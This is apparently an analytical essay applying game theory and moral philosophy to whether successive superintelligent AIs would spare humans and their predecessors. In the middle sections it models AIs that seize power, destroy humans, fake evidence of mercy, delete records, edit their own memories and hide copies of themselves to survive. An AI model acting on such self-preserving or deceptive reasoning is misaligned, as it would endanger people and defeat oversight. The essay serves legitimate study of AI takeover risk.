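An AI that is unlikely enough to be overtaken can break the norm just as a last agent would. With the numbers above, any selfish AI whose p is below 0.02 will destroy its predecessor. Suppose that each AI is harder to overtake than the one before, perhaps because capability is approaching a physical limit, so that p is 50% for the first AI and halves at each step. For the sixth, p is about 1.6%, so it will not spare the fifth. If all of them can foresee this, the fifth has no reason to spare the fourth, and so on back to the first AI, which destroys humans even though it has a 50% chance of falling into a successor's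 power.

A short chain can still sustain the norm, as long as nobody knows where it will end. If p is 50% at every step, the chance that the chain continues for another ten AIs is about one in a thousand, yet every AI in it compares the same 25 with the same 1. The norm requires p to stay high enough for every agent, which is a stronger condition than premise 1 seems to impose. The first AI has to be unsure of its own supremacy and believe that its successors will be unsure of theirs.

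### How a few enforcers could stop the unravelling

The first AI can't be certain that all its successors will be selfish. Some might enforce the norm even if nothing could ever overtake them, because they have moral convictions or suspect that they are in one of the tests that Turchin describes. Suppose that 5% of successors are like this and that the other 95% treat merciful and merciless predecessors alike. With p = 0.5, sparing humans still brings the first AI 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, which is more than the AI gives up by sparing them.

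These few enforcers also give a selfish B a reason to spare an innocent A, because C might be an enforcer. B has no reason to spare a guilty A, provided the enforcers follow a standing norm and do not blame B for destroying one. A selfish B therefore treats A as an enforcer would. Once most successors behave this way, the first AI's gain from sparing humans rises from 1.25 towards 25. Only selfish AIs that know they are safe will still ignore the norm.

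The margin in this example is thin, because at least 4% of successors must be enforcers for sparing humans to break even. Some successors might also destroy the AI because it kept humans alive, for instance if they saw humans as a hazard that might one day build a rival. If 1% of successors would do this, the benefit of sparing humans would fall from 1.25 to 1, which only equals the cost, and the selfish majority would have no reason to spare humans.

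If p is 0.01, enforcers cannot help, because sparing humans would bring the AI only 0.5 even if every successor enforced the norm.

### Successors that the AI controls or agrees with

The argument from successors becomes weaker as an AI gets better at aligning the AIs it builds, because premises 1 and 2 both become weaker. An AI that can reliably give its successors the goals it wants has little to fear from them. In the example, an AI that is 99% sure of controlling whatever replaces it has p = 0.01 and does better by destroying humans.

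Such an AI has some reason to doubt its own confidence. If it can destroy its makers against their wishes, their attempt to control a more capable agent has failed, and its own attempt might fail too. Controlling the AIs it builds also would not protect it from AIs it did not build. Both are reasons to put p above zero, but neither shows that p is above 2%.

An AI that shares its successor's goals may not mind being replaced, even if it has no control over the successor. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, studied games between dynasties in which each player lives for one period but cares about its own payoffs and those of later members of its dynasty. When everyone can observe the past, the game has the same equilibria as one between players who live forever.

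A paperclip maximiser whose successor also maximises paperclips belongs to a dynasty of this kind. If the successor is better at making paperclips, the older AI should welcome its replacement. The successor can pursue the goal in its place, so Turchin's argument that most goals give an agent a reason to preserve itself does not apply. Suppose an AI expects its successor to achieve 99% of what the AI wants, even after destroying it. Mercy is then worth 1 to the AI rather than 100, and pqb falls from 25 to 0.25. The benefit b stays large only for an AI whose goals differ a good deal from its successor's, or that wants to keep existing for its own sake.

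An AI may also have other ways to protect itself. In Cigno's model, people can save for old age instead of relying on their children, and when savings earn more interest, families can sustain fewer constitutions. An AI's equivalent of savings might be hidden copies of itself or colonies too distant to attack. If these would preserve 97% of what it stands to lose, the norm protects only the remaining 3%, and pqb is 0.75. Adults in the model who decide to live on savings have no children, because children would cost them money and bring no return. Similarly, an AI that distrusts the norm could lower p by building nothing stronger than itself, as long as nobody else builds something stronger.

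A dynasty still faces threats from outside. The chain becomes a contest between lineages, each acting like a single long-lived player, and p becomes the chance that a rival lineage takes over. A lineage that expects to deal with others for a long time comes closer than a lone AI to meeting the conditions of the folk theorems. But if one lineage is dominant and its members trust their successors, premise 1 is false for every member.

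### Punishment that pays, and the pretexts it invites

An AI that destroys a guilty predecessor saves c and may also acquire land, energy and computers. The threat of punishment is credible because the punisher gains by carrying it out, as with Cigno's families. By contrast, in many accounts of social norms, punishing offenders leaves the punisher worse off, so it is hard to explain why anyone would do it.

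An offender also could not easily escape the penalty by proposing a new norm. Cigno considers an adult who underpays her parent and offers her own children a new constitution with better terms. The children do better to reject it, because under the old one they now owe her nothing. An AI that destroyed humans and then proposed a more lenient norm could expect its successor to reject it for the same reason.

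But the profit also gives every successor a motive to find its predecessor guilty. Suppose that A spared humans and that B wants what A owns. B can destroy A and tell C that A was an offender. Let s be the probability that C sees through this pretext, given that it knows what B did. B has reason to leave A alone only if

pqsb > c.

With p and q both 0.5 and b = 100, s must be greater than 4% if c is 1, which does not seem demanding, but greater than 80% if c is 20. c is what B gives up by leaving A alone, and it could be large because an AI that has just lost power may own far more than humans ever did.

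A generous norm is more exposed to this danger than a minimal one, because a predecessor that keeps its property has more for others to take. It is also harder to tell whether anyone has broken a generous norm. Chakrabarti's definition of Replacing covers added suffering and ecological damage as well as killing, and any AI that ran the world for a thousand years would have done something that a hostile successor could describe in those terms. A norm that only forbids extermination leaves less room for pretexts, because C can check whether humans still exist.

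### Why recent records are not enough

C cannot tell a justified punishment from a pretext unless it knows what A did. If A destroyed an earlier AI and claimed to be punishing it, C also has to know what that AI did, and so on back to the start of the chain. Economists have studied what happens when players can see only part of this history.

Bhaskar (1994), in *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded*, considered a society in which the young can support the old but see only what a limited number of earlier people gave. If people do not randomise their choices, even mild limits on what they know about the past rule out any support for the old. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) is the published version of this analysis.

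The reasoning is easiest to follow in a chain where each AI can see only its predecessor's act. C sees that B destroyed A, but not what A did to humans, so C must treat B the same way whether A was guilty or innocent. Destroying A also saves B the same c in either case. B's best choice therefore doesn't depend on A's guilt, so A has no reason to spare humans.

If each AI can see two acts back, C can see what A did, but D, which will decide what happens to C, sees only what B and C did. D cannot reward C for taking A's conduct into account, so C has no reason to do so. C will then treat B the same whether A was guilty or innocent, so B again has no reason to treat a guilty A differently from an innocent one. The same argument works for any fixed number of acts. The oldest act that one AI can see is always hidden from the next, so no AI has a reason to respond to it. Once no AI responds to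 the oldest act, the argument applies to the next oldest, and eventually to all of them.

There is one exception, in which C spares a merciful B just often enough to make B exactly indifferent between sparing A and destroying it. B then loses nothing by sparing an innocent A and destroying a guilty one. Bhaskar showed that people who randomise in this way can sustain support for the old even when they know little about the past. But this fails if each person's preferences vary slightly and at random. B is then almost never exactly indifferent, so it follows its own slight preference and ignores A's record. The only remaining outcome is that nobody gives anything.

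Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, extended the result to a wide class of games in which players move one at a time and at most one of them can see far into the past. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that cooperation fails in some classes of games if newcomers see only recent events.

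The result does not hold in games where several players move at once, because each can then respond to the past, expecting the others to do the same. This gives Assadi's society of AIs, which decide together whether to permit a seizure, another advantage over a line of single rulers.

Less detailed records can also help. In an example by Bhaskar and colleagues, each agent can give up 1 unit so that its predecessor gains 2, and sees only how many of the previous two agents gave. Each agent gives if both did and refuses otherwise. An agent that sees only one gave cannot tell which. If it assumes that the more recent one refused, it expects its own successor to refuse whatever it does, so it refuses too. Cooperation is then an equilibrium that survives small random differences in the agents' preferences. It would not survive them if agents could see exactly who had given.

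A standing label could in principle solve the problem because it sums up the whole past, so C would need to know only A's label and what B did to A. The models of standing assume that everyone can see these labels, but somebody has to keep them accurate. Bhaskar suggested in 1994 that money may serve this purpose in human societies. A worker who accepts money from the old for her produce can later use it to show the young that she gave something up, without anyone having to remember it. A chain of AIs would need a token that only agents who kept the norm could obtain.

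Testimony is a poor substitute for such a token. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that even if everyone could inform their successors about the past, it would still be an equilibrium for nobody to do so. They also expect people to misreport the past when it affects their own prospects. The seller of a firm, for example, would describe whichever history raised the price. B has the same motive to tell C that A was guilty.

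Anderlini and colleagues studied players who know about the past only from private messages within their own dynasty. If there are at least three dynasties and they care enough about their descendants, then in a broad class of games almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, including some in which a dynasty gets less than the worst payoff the others could force on it in a single round if it played its best response. In these equilibria some players hold false beliefs that their predecessors cannot convincingly correct. A chain that relied on such messages might keep the norm of sparing the weak, but it could just as well settle on a much crueller one.

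### Competition between lineages

So far, we have treated the probability that a successor enforces the norm as fixed. But if several lineages of AIs compete for resources, the one that overtakes the others is likely to have grown quickly, and sparing the weak slows growth. A lineage that leaves the Earth to humans has fewer resources to build with, so its rivals may overtake it even if all its members keep the norm.

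Suppose that enforcers make up 5% of lineages, that the rest ignore the norm, and that keeping it reduces a lineage's growth by 0.1% in each round of expansion. After about 234 rounds, the enforcers' share falls below 4%, the point at which sparing humans was no longer worthwhile in the earlier example. If the norm reduces growth by only one millionth, as with Turchin's modest request, the same decline takes about 234,000 rounds. A norm that slows growth so little could last long enough for the competition to end in some other way.

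Competition may favour the lineages that need the norm least. If each member is content for a like-minded successor to replace it, the lineage avoids the burden of sparing others and can upgrade without resistance from its older members.

Punishment could reverse the trend if the lineages that keep the norm act together against one that breaks it. They would have to act before the offender outgrows all of them combined, because at that point it is already the next dominant agent. They would therefore need to detect what the offender did quickly and agree that it broke the norm.

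AIs might instead escape the competition through binding agreements on how fast each lineage may grow and what kinds of successor it may build. Such agreements could indefinitely protect a norm that puts those who keep it at a disadvantage. But AIs able to enforce them would also have much more control over their successors, which would lower p and weaken their selfish reason for including humans in the agreement.

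## Whether the treatment of the weak can be known, and what it reveals

In the models so far, a successor has a fixed chance q of knowing an AI's record. A real successor would have to reconstruct that record from archives, witnesses and whatever remained of the weaker agents. It could then use what it learned in two ways.

A successor might punish an AI for destroying humans because a norm requires it, or it might take the destruction as evidence that the AI is dangerous. The first response is like a court fining a driver for speeding, whether or not the driver is likely to speed again, and the second is like an insurer raising the driver's premium because people who speed tend to have accidents. Punishment under a norm works only if the agents involved broadly agree about who deserves it. An agent that has never heard of the norm can still treat conduct as evidence, but it learns something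 only if dangerous agents treat the weak differently from safe ones.

### When observers disagree

The leading eight norms come from models of public assessment, in which everyone agrees on each individual's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this to a central authority assigning reputations that the whole population adopts. Under private assessment, each observer judges separately, and a single mistake can spread.

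Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, illustrate this with three people who at first think well of one another. The second helps the first, but the third misjudges this, decides that the second is bad, and refuses to help the second. The other two still think the second is good, so they decide that the third is bad for refusing.

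*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of the leading eight strategies fail to evolve under these conditions, and that the few that do evolve cannot sustain full cooperation.

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, traced the problem to a single quantity, how much observers' opinions agree. They proved that if those opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to help Bob while Carol watches. Ann's reputation will depend on what Carol thinks of Bob, and she can't infer that from her own opinion of him. She therefore does best to treat everyone alike, helping everybody if the gain in reputation is worth more than c and nobody if it isn't. In a chain, B is in Ann's position when deciding how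 to treat A. If B cannot predict what C will think of A, it has no reason to treat a guilty A differently from an innocent one, and premise 4 fails.

Gossip and shared experience bring opinions closer together, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. But B can't exchange opinions with a successor that does not exist yet, so the two would have to rely on an archive they both trust.

Stern judging, a norm that condemns anyone who helps a bad agent, copes worst with disagreement. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) showed that under this norm about half the population ends up seeing any given agent as good, however rare mistakes are. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) proved in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* that reputations settle into a single equilibrium under each of five common norms,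 including stern judging, so starting out in agreement does not prevent this split. Cheats then look no worse than anyone else, and Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that stern judging is never stable under private assessment.

Simple standing approves of anyone who helps, whatever the recipient deserved, so two observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the helper. The norm can be stable, but only when the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) is neither too low nor too high. When observers made mistakes 10% of the time, it was stable at a ratio of 3, but not at 1.1 or below, or at 20 or above. When the ratio is too high, agents who think well of everybody can invade.

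That upper limit is a problem for the argument about AI, in which survival is worth far more than what an AI gives up by sparing another. In the chain's numerical example, b is 100 times c, and an AI gives up 1 to earn a good record worth pqb = 25. Suppose B thinks A is guilty and C will judge B by simple standing. B saves 1 by destroying A but loses an expected 25 if C thinks A was innocent, so it should destroy A only if the chance that C disagrees is below 4%. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and each AI misjudges 5% of cases, C will disagree nearly 10% of the time. B then spares A to be safe, and A could have destroyed humans without being punished.

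Under stern judging, B would also be penalized for sparing a guilty A, so it does best by acting on its own verdict as long as C has at least a 52% chance of sharing it. Under this norm, each verdict depends on the verdict about the AI before, so mistakes accumulate along the chain. With the same 5% error rate, B and C would agree about the first AI 90% of the time, about the fifth 67% of the time, and about the sixteenth less than 52% of the time. From then on, B does better by destroying its predecessor, whatever its verdict.

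### Missing records and false ones

In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) compared two ways information can go missing when everyone otherwise agrees. In the first, nobody sees what a donor did, and the donor keeps its old reputation. This makes cooperation no harder to sustain, because if observers see only one act in four, each act is a quarter as likely to change the donor's reputation, but a reputation lasts four times as long and is worth four times as much.

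In the second, reputations fade, so others sometimes don't know whether an agent is good or bad. If they know its reputation with probability q, cooperation is stable only if qb > c, the condition Nowak and Sigmund found for image scoring.

Kim and Murase point out that the first result applies only to players who stay in the game long enough for their reputations to change many times. It therefore does not cover an AI in a chain, which decides the fate of one predecessor and then faces one judgement. For that AI, the chance that its successor knows its record still matters.

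Full cooperation in the fading model also requires donors to help recipients whose reputation they don't know, a rule that Kim and Murase compare to "innocent until proven guilty". In a chain, that presumption would reward an AI for deleting the evidence against it. If successors treated a missing record as proof of guilt, an AI would gain nothing by deleting its record, but AIs that lost their records by accident would be condemned too. The rule would also tempt B to delete A's records, since B could then take everything A owned.

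Harsher punishment can make up for fading reputations. Suppose donors punish bad recipients, doing them harm β, instead of just refusing to help them. Cooperation can then be stable if q(b + β) is greater than both c and the donor's loss from punishing. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.2, refusal alone is too weak a threat, because qb is 0.6, which is less than c. If punishing takes 0.5 from the donor and 4 from the recipient, q(b + β) is 1.4, which is enough. Punishment also helps when offenders pass for cooperators, but it backfires when observers often mistake the innocent for the guilty. Everyone can then end up worse off than if nobody ever helped.

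Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out how much error a norm can tolerate when opinions are public. Let ε be the chance that a refusal passes for help, which they note might happen because defectors deceive bystanders. Let m be the chance that someone who means to help fails to, and μ the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation. Stern judging is then stable if

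b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − m)(1 − 2μ)].

If half of all refusals are mistaken for help, a tenth of attempts to help fail, and observers assign the wrong reputation 5% of the time, b must be about 2.5 times c. As ε approaches 1, the required ratio of b to c grows without limit.

The same idea applies to an AI that destroys humans and then fakes evidence that it spared them. Suppose the fake costs f and would deceive an informed successor with probability ε. Honest mercy is the better choice if

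pqb(1 − ε) > c − f.

With pqb = 25, c = 1 and a fake that takes no resources, the AI is better off sparing humans unless the fake works more than 96% of the time. If sparing them takes more resources (c = 20), because the norm lets humans keep their land and property, the AI is better off faking once the fake works more than 20% of the time. If faking takes more resources than actually sparing them, the AI has no reason to fake.

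### Records of an agent's own acts

Standing norms need a record of the whole past, or a label that sums it up. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, found that a simpler record is enough in some games. Each player's record is the number of times it has defected, whatever the reason. Two players who meet cooperate only if both their counts are below a fixed limit.

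This works in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at once. Set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0. Let g be the extra amount a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, and l the amount a player loses by cooperating with a defector. The simple rule can be stable if

g < l/(1 + l).

Refusing to cooperate with a bad partner adds to a player's own count, so a player close to the limit is tempted to cooperate with that partner to protect its record. A large l removes this temptation because the player loses more by cooperating with a defector. If l is 4, the rule works for any g below 0.8, and up to 80% of players can be cooperators when they live for a long time and mistakes are rare.

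The donation game never meets this condition, because helping lowers the helper's payoff by c whatever the other player does, so g and l are equal. Clark and colleagues showed that records of this kind cannot support any stable cooperation when g and l are equal. A line of single rulers resembles the donation game, because an AI that has lost power can do nothing to change what its successor gains by destroying it.

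In Assadi's society, by contrast, several AIs may be strong enough to hurt one another. An AI that holds back while another attacks it could lose far more than an attacker would gain by striking first. Counting each AI's attacks might then be enough to keep the peace, without anyone having to decide which attacks were justified.

### Mercy as a signal to strangers

The open letters also appeal to possible observers outside the chain, such as aliens and the owners of a simulation. An AI that has defeated every rival on Earth cannot be sure that nobody stronger exists elsewhere. Under the "grabby aliens" model, some civilisations expand very fast and humanity has appeared early, so others might arrive within hundreds of millions of years. An AI could not undo killing humans if it later met someone who objected, so it has some reason to wait.

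If this is right, even the last AI in a chain would have a reason to spare its predecessor, as long as it put the chance of meeting a stronger stranger above the break-even level (2% in the earlier example). The norm would then not unravel. But the stranger would have to care how the AI had treated weaker agents, and an alien that did not expect to be overtaken would lack the motive in premise 5. It would be more like the insurer, interested in past conduct mainly as evidence of whether the AI is safe to deal with.

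An alien would learn little from an AI sparing its creators if the AI gave up almost nothing to do so. Suppose half of all AIs would be safe neighbours and half dangerous ones. Nearly all the safe ones, say 99%, spare their creators, but so do 90% of the dangerous ones, because they lose almost nothing by it. If the alien finds humans alive, its estimate that the AI is safe should rise only from 50% to 52%. If it finds that the AI destroyed them, the estimate should fall to 9%. If aliens leave others alone unless they look dangerous, the AI has good reason to avoid that fall. If aliens trust nobody without strong evidence of good character, keeping a few humans alive will hardly help the AI.

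More generous treatment would be better evidence if dangerous AIs were unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires. The two uses of a record therefore conflict, because mercy is most convincing as a signal when it requires a large sacrifice, which is also when fear of punishment is least likely to protect humans.

The AI's motive matters too. If it spared humans only because it feared someone stronger, it has shown that threats work on it. That might reassure a stronger alien, but it should not reassure a weaker one, because the AI would have no reason to fear it.

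An AI also cannot know what strangers want. An alien AI that serves its own makers might punish the destruction of humans, while one that destroyed its makers might not care. The owners of a simulation could be looking for ruthless agents. The incentive to show mercy depends on how much more likely an observer is to reward mercy than to punish it. If the chances are 3% and 2%, the AI has only a difference of one percentage point to weigh against what it gives up by showing mercy.

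### What an observer could check

Aliens would find human welfare hard to verify from a distance. A powerful telescope might show lit cities on Earth, but not whether the people in them were free or whether an AI was forcing them to look happy. An AI might use fewer resources by killing humans and broadcasting invented scenes of their lives than by looking after them. Aliens who expected this would ignore such broadcasts, so an AI that did look after humans would get no credit for it. It could invite inspectors or leave durable records, but the inspectors would have to trust that it was not controlling what they saw.

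A successor on Earth could check more easily. If it finds humans alive, it can infer that none of its predecessors exterminated them, however many there were. Living humans are therefore close to the token of good conduct that a chain needs, although an AI could counterfeit them by wiping out humanity and later growing new people from stored DNA.

If humans are gone, their absence does not show who killed them. B may have destroyed A, taken over its archives, and blamed it for killings that B committed. To prevent this, A could store copies of its records where B couldn't reach them, but C would have to find those copies and decide whether A had forged them.

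### When AIs can read each other's minds

Advanced AIs may have better evidence about each other than past conduct. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that two superintelligences could make reliable agreements by reading and understanding each other's minds. The two AIs could also supervise the building of a third AI that both trusted, and gradually hand it power until it could carry out the deal.

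They illustrate mind-reading with FairBot, a program they studied with their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. FairBot plays the prisoner's dilemma once, against a program whose code it can read. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

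An alien that could examine an AI in this way would not need surviving humans as evidence of the AI's character. The alien might see that the AI would keep an agreement with an equal but had destroyed its creators because they were too weak to matter. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI may keep its promises to those who can tell whether it will, and break its promises to humans, who cannot.

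But an AI that opened its mind to a stranger would reveal its goals, its abilities and any weakness the stranger could exploit, and the stranger might be clever enough to display a false mind in return. An AI that did not know which of them was stronger might refuse, and then both sides would have to judge by outward evidence, such as how the other had treated its creators.

An AI that has lost power may not be able to refuse to have its mind read. If B controls the computers A runs on, B can search A's memories for what A did to humans. This would raise q, the chance that A's record is known, and make faked evidence less likely to work. Mind-reading could therefore strengthen a norm that rewards conduct, while making conduct less useful as evidence of character. But A would have a strong reason to edit its memories before it lost power, and B would need a motive to act on what it found.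 If B had destroyed A, C would have to learn the truth from B's mind.

### Sparing the weak when nobody is watching

One version of the argument does not depend on a record of past behavior. An AI may expect its successor to reason much as it does. Whether it decides to destroy or spare a weaker agent, its successor will probably make the same decision about it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this idea from Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1985 called people who reason this way superrational. In a prisoner's dilemma, superrational players cooperate because each knows that the others will reach the same conclusion it does.

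Let d be the amount by which an AI should raise its estimate of the successor's mercy if it decides to be merciful itself. If p is the chance that a successor will overtake it, sparing humans pays if

p × d × b > c.

With p = 0.5, b = 100 and c = 1, d must be greater than 2%. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should work out d.

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. If no successor will learn what the AI did, its choice cannot affect how successors behave, so d is zero and, under this theory, the AI should destroy humans if it gains anything by doing so.

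Evidential decision theory counts everything a choice would be evidence for. An AI that chooses mercy gets some evidence that similar minds do too, so d may be positive. But d could also be negative, because an AI might believe that ruthless agents are the ones that survive, and its own ruthlessness would then be evidence that it will survive.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Two calculators given the same sum show the same answer, although neither affects the other. On this theory, d is the chance that the successor runs the same procedure on the same problem, assuming that any successor that doesn't would ignore the AI's reasoning. If the AI puts that chance at 5%, its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5, which is more than it gives up by showing mercy.

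A difference in power makes it less likely that two AIs face the same problem. Players in the prisoner's dilemma choose from identical positions, but a successor in a chain knows more than its predecessor and may have less to fear. Suppose both AIs show mercy when p × d × b is greater than c, where p is the chance of being overtaken and d is 5%. The first has a 50% chance of being overtaken, so it spares humans. Its successor puts its own chance at 10%, which makes mercy worth only 0.5, less than c, so it destroys the first AI.

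Greater intelligence may also change the procedure itself. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare a young AI's promises to a four-year-old's, which few people feel bound by as adults. Their comparison concerns promises, but a successor could see an older AI's reasoning about mercy the same way.

Updateless decision theory, which is related to functional decision theory, offers a partial answer. Under this theory, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned its position. Suppose an AI that doesn't yet know its place in the chain has an even chance of being overtaken or of being supreme. If every AI always spares the weak, this AI gives up 1 and has a 50% chance of receiving 100, for an expected gain of 49. An updateless agent will therefore spare the weak even after it learns that it is supreme, when it loses 1 by doing so and gains nothing. A weaker AI can rely on this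 only if it has good reason to think that the AI above it is also updateless.

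## Whether reciprocity can protect those who can never repay

Humans overtaken by an AI would be permanently dependent, able to receive benefits but never again to give or withhold them, or to retaliate. Because one old theory treats justice as a bargain from which every party gains, philosophers have long argued about what others owe those in this position, usually with animals and people with severe disabilities in mind.

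### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 book on the principles of morals, Hume argued that rules of justice exist only because they are useful. To support this, he described situations where they would be useless. If nature gave everyone all they could want, nobody would have thought of property. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owns it.

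He then imagined a species living among humans, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not bind us. They could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us. He wrote that society requires some degree of equality, while this relationship would be only command on one side and obedience on the other.

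Hume thought animals were plainly in this position, but he was less comfortable with the human cases. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine" the same relationship, and that Europeans had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Sugden points out in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* (2019) that Hume never explains what made this treatment unjust as well as inhumane.

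Women were Hume's other example. In many nations men denied them all property, and together were strong enough to keep doing so. But women could commonly "break the confederacy", because individual men wanted their company and affection. A weak group can escape domination if it has something to offer some of the strong, but Hume's imaginary creatures have nothing to offer that humans could not take.

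### Justice as a bargain

The theory of justice as mutual advantage holds that just rules are those self-interested agents would accept because each does better when everyone complies. Philosophers call this extra benefit the cooperative surplus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, each member must gain from including every other, so a party to the agreement must be able to add to what society produces, or at least threaten to disrupt it.

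David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most influential modern version. Gauthier wanted to show that even people who care nothing for others have reason to be moral, and he accepted that his theory left out those with nothing to bargain with. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) cites a summary by Peter Vallentyne that adds children and future generations to the list. Gauthier advised readers who found this repugnant to trust the theory over their intuitions.

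Most critics have trusted their intuitions and argued that a theory is not a theory of justice at all if it gives nothing to the people who most need protection, an argument known as the Vulnerability Objection.

### A game in which providers share with the helpless

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) replied that the objection assumes what he calls the Contribution Requirement, that only those who can and do contribute to the surplus have a claim to any of it. He argued that the theory can do without this requirement, and gave an example of a society that drops it and still benefits its productive members.

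The example is the Provider-Recipient game, which Vanderschraaf developed further in his 2019 book *Strategic Justice*. As Eriksson (2022) describes it in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, players are randomly paired and assigned roles in each round. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and a rejection destroys the good for both players. An inactive recipient cannot respond, so the provider alone decides how to divide the good. Players are sometimes active and sometimes inactive, and nobody knows how long the game will last.

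These payoffs are illustrative and may not be the ones Vanderschraaf used. The whole good is worth 1, and a share is worth the square root of its size, as in Shubik's family example, so half the good is worth about 0.707. The table shows what a player gets from one round in each position under three possible rules.

| Player's position | Share with everyone | Share only with active recipients | Share with nobody |
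|---|---|---|---|
| Provider facing an active recipient | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Provider facing an inactive recipient | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |
| Active recipient | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Inactive recipient | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.83 | 2.41 | 2 |

The last column assumes that active recipients do not destroy the good out of spite. Everyone does best when the rule is to share with everyone, even though inactive recipients cannot enforce it. A provider who shares with an inactive recipient gives up about 0.29, but gains about 0.71 when she is inactive herself.

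Each provider would still prefer to keep the whole good while others went on sharing. Vanderschraaf prevents this with labels much like good and bad standing. Players are innocent until they offer an innocent partner less than half, and guilty from then on. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one.

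Suppose Ann, a provider, keeps the whole good when she faces an innocent inactive recipient. She gains 0.29 and becomes guilty. Over the next four rounds, one in each position, an active recipient rejects her offer, an inactive one cannot stop her from keeping everything, and she receives nothing in either round as a recipient. She gets 1 over those four rounds instead of 2.83, an average loss of 0.46 a round, so cheating leaves her worse off if she can expect even one more round.

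Providers gain by refusing the guilty, as donors do under a standing norm, but active recipients have less reason to punish. A recipient who rejects half a good from a guilty provider gives up 0.71, and under the rule as Eriksson states it, accepting would not make the recipient guilty, so a selfish recipient would accept. Sharing can still survive. Even if recipients accepted a token offer from Ann, other providers would still give her nothing, and she would get about 2 in every four rounds rather than 2.83. She therefore does better to share if she expects at least about one and a half more rounds.

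### Where the threshold of 0.2929 comes from

In the table, the player is a provider facing an inactive recipient as often as she is inactive. Vanderschraaf also considered a less fortunate player, who faces an inactive recipient every time she is a provider. She would gain more than most from a rule that let her ignore inactive people. According to Eriksson, Vanderschraaf found that she still does better under the rule of sharing with everyone if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

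Eriksson doesn't derive this figure, but it equals 1 − √½, and the payoffs in the table reproduce it if the player is never an active recipient. Let λ be the share of rounds in which she is inactive. She is a provider in the rest. If everyone shares with everyone, she gets half a good in every round, worth √½. If providers share only with active recipients, she gets 1 as a provider and nothing when inactive, for an average of 1 − λ. Sharing with everyone is better for her if

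√½ > 1 − λ, or equivalently λ > 1 − √½ ≈ 0.2929.

If she is inactive 40% of the time, she gets 0.71 a round under the generous rule and 0.6 under the rule that ignores the inactive. If she is inactive only 20% of the time, she still gets 0.71 under the generous rule but would get 0.8 under the other, so she would prefer that providers ignore the inactive.

The same condition follows from the donation game. A provider who shares gives up c = 0.2929, and the recipient gains b = 0.7071. If a player receives b in a fraction λ of rounds and gives up c in the rest, sharing leaves the player better off when λb > (1 − λ)c. Because b and c add up to 1, this simplifies to λ > c.

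The threshold falls when half a good is nearly as valuable as a whole one. If half the food kept a person alive and was worth 0.9 of the full amount, she would only have to be inactive for a tenth of the time. If half was worth exactly half, the threshold would be 0.5. But someone who will never be inactive has λ = 0, so she gains nothing from the generous rule at any positive c.

### Leaving out the permanently weak

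Vanderschraaf wrote that his inactive players represent the fact that everyone is vulnerable at some point and "some are vulnerable all their lives". Eriksson accepts the first half of this claim but not the second. She thinks the important question is what happens to a person whose own share of inactive rounds approaches 1, rather than how often a provider faces inactive recipients.

The productive players could instead share with everyone except those who will never be active again. However few people this excludes, everyone else does better, because they keep their insurance against temporary weakness and the same surplus goes to fewer people. In the example above, a provider gains 0.29 each time she faces a permanently inactive recipient and keeps the whole good. If that happens in one round in ten, she gains about 0.03 a round on average. She loses nothing by it, because she will never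 be in that recipient's position.

The labels can enforce this rule just as well as the generous one, provided the players agree that refusing to help a permanently inactive person makes nobody guilty. Eriksson says that the right system of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour among selfish agents, as economists also conclude from the folk theorems. Vanderschraaf has shown that self-interested people could protect the permanently weak, but has not shown why they would choose to.

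The generous rule is an equilibrium once it is in force. But all the productive players would gain if they changed it together, and only people who could not stop them would lose.

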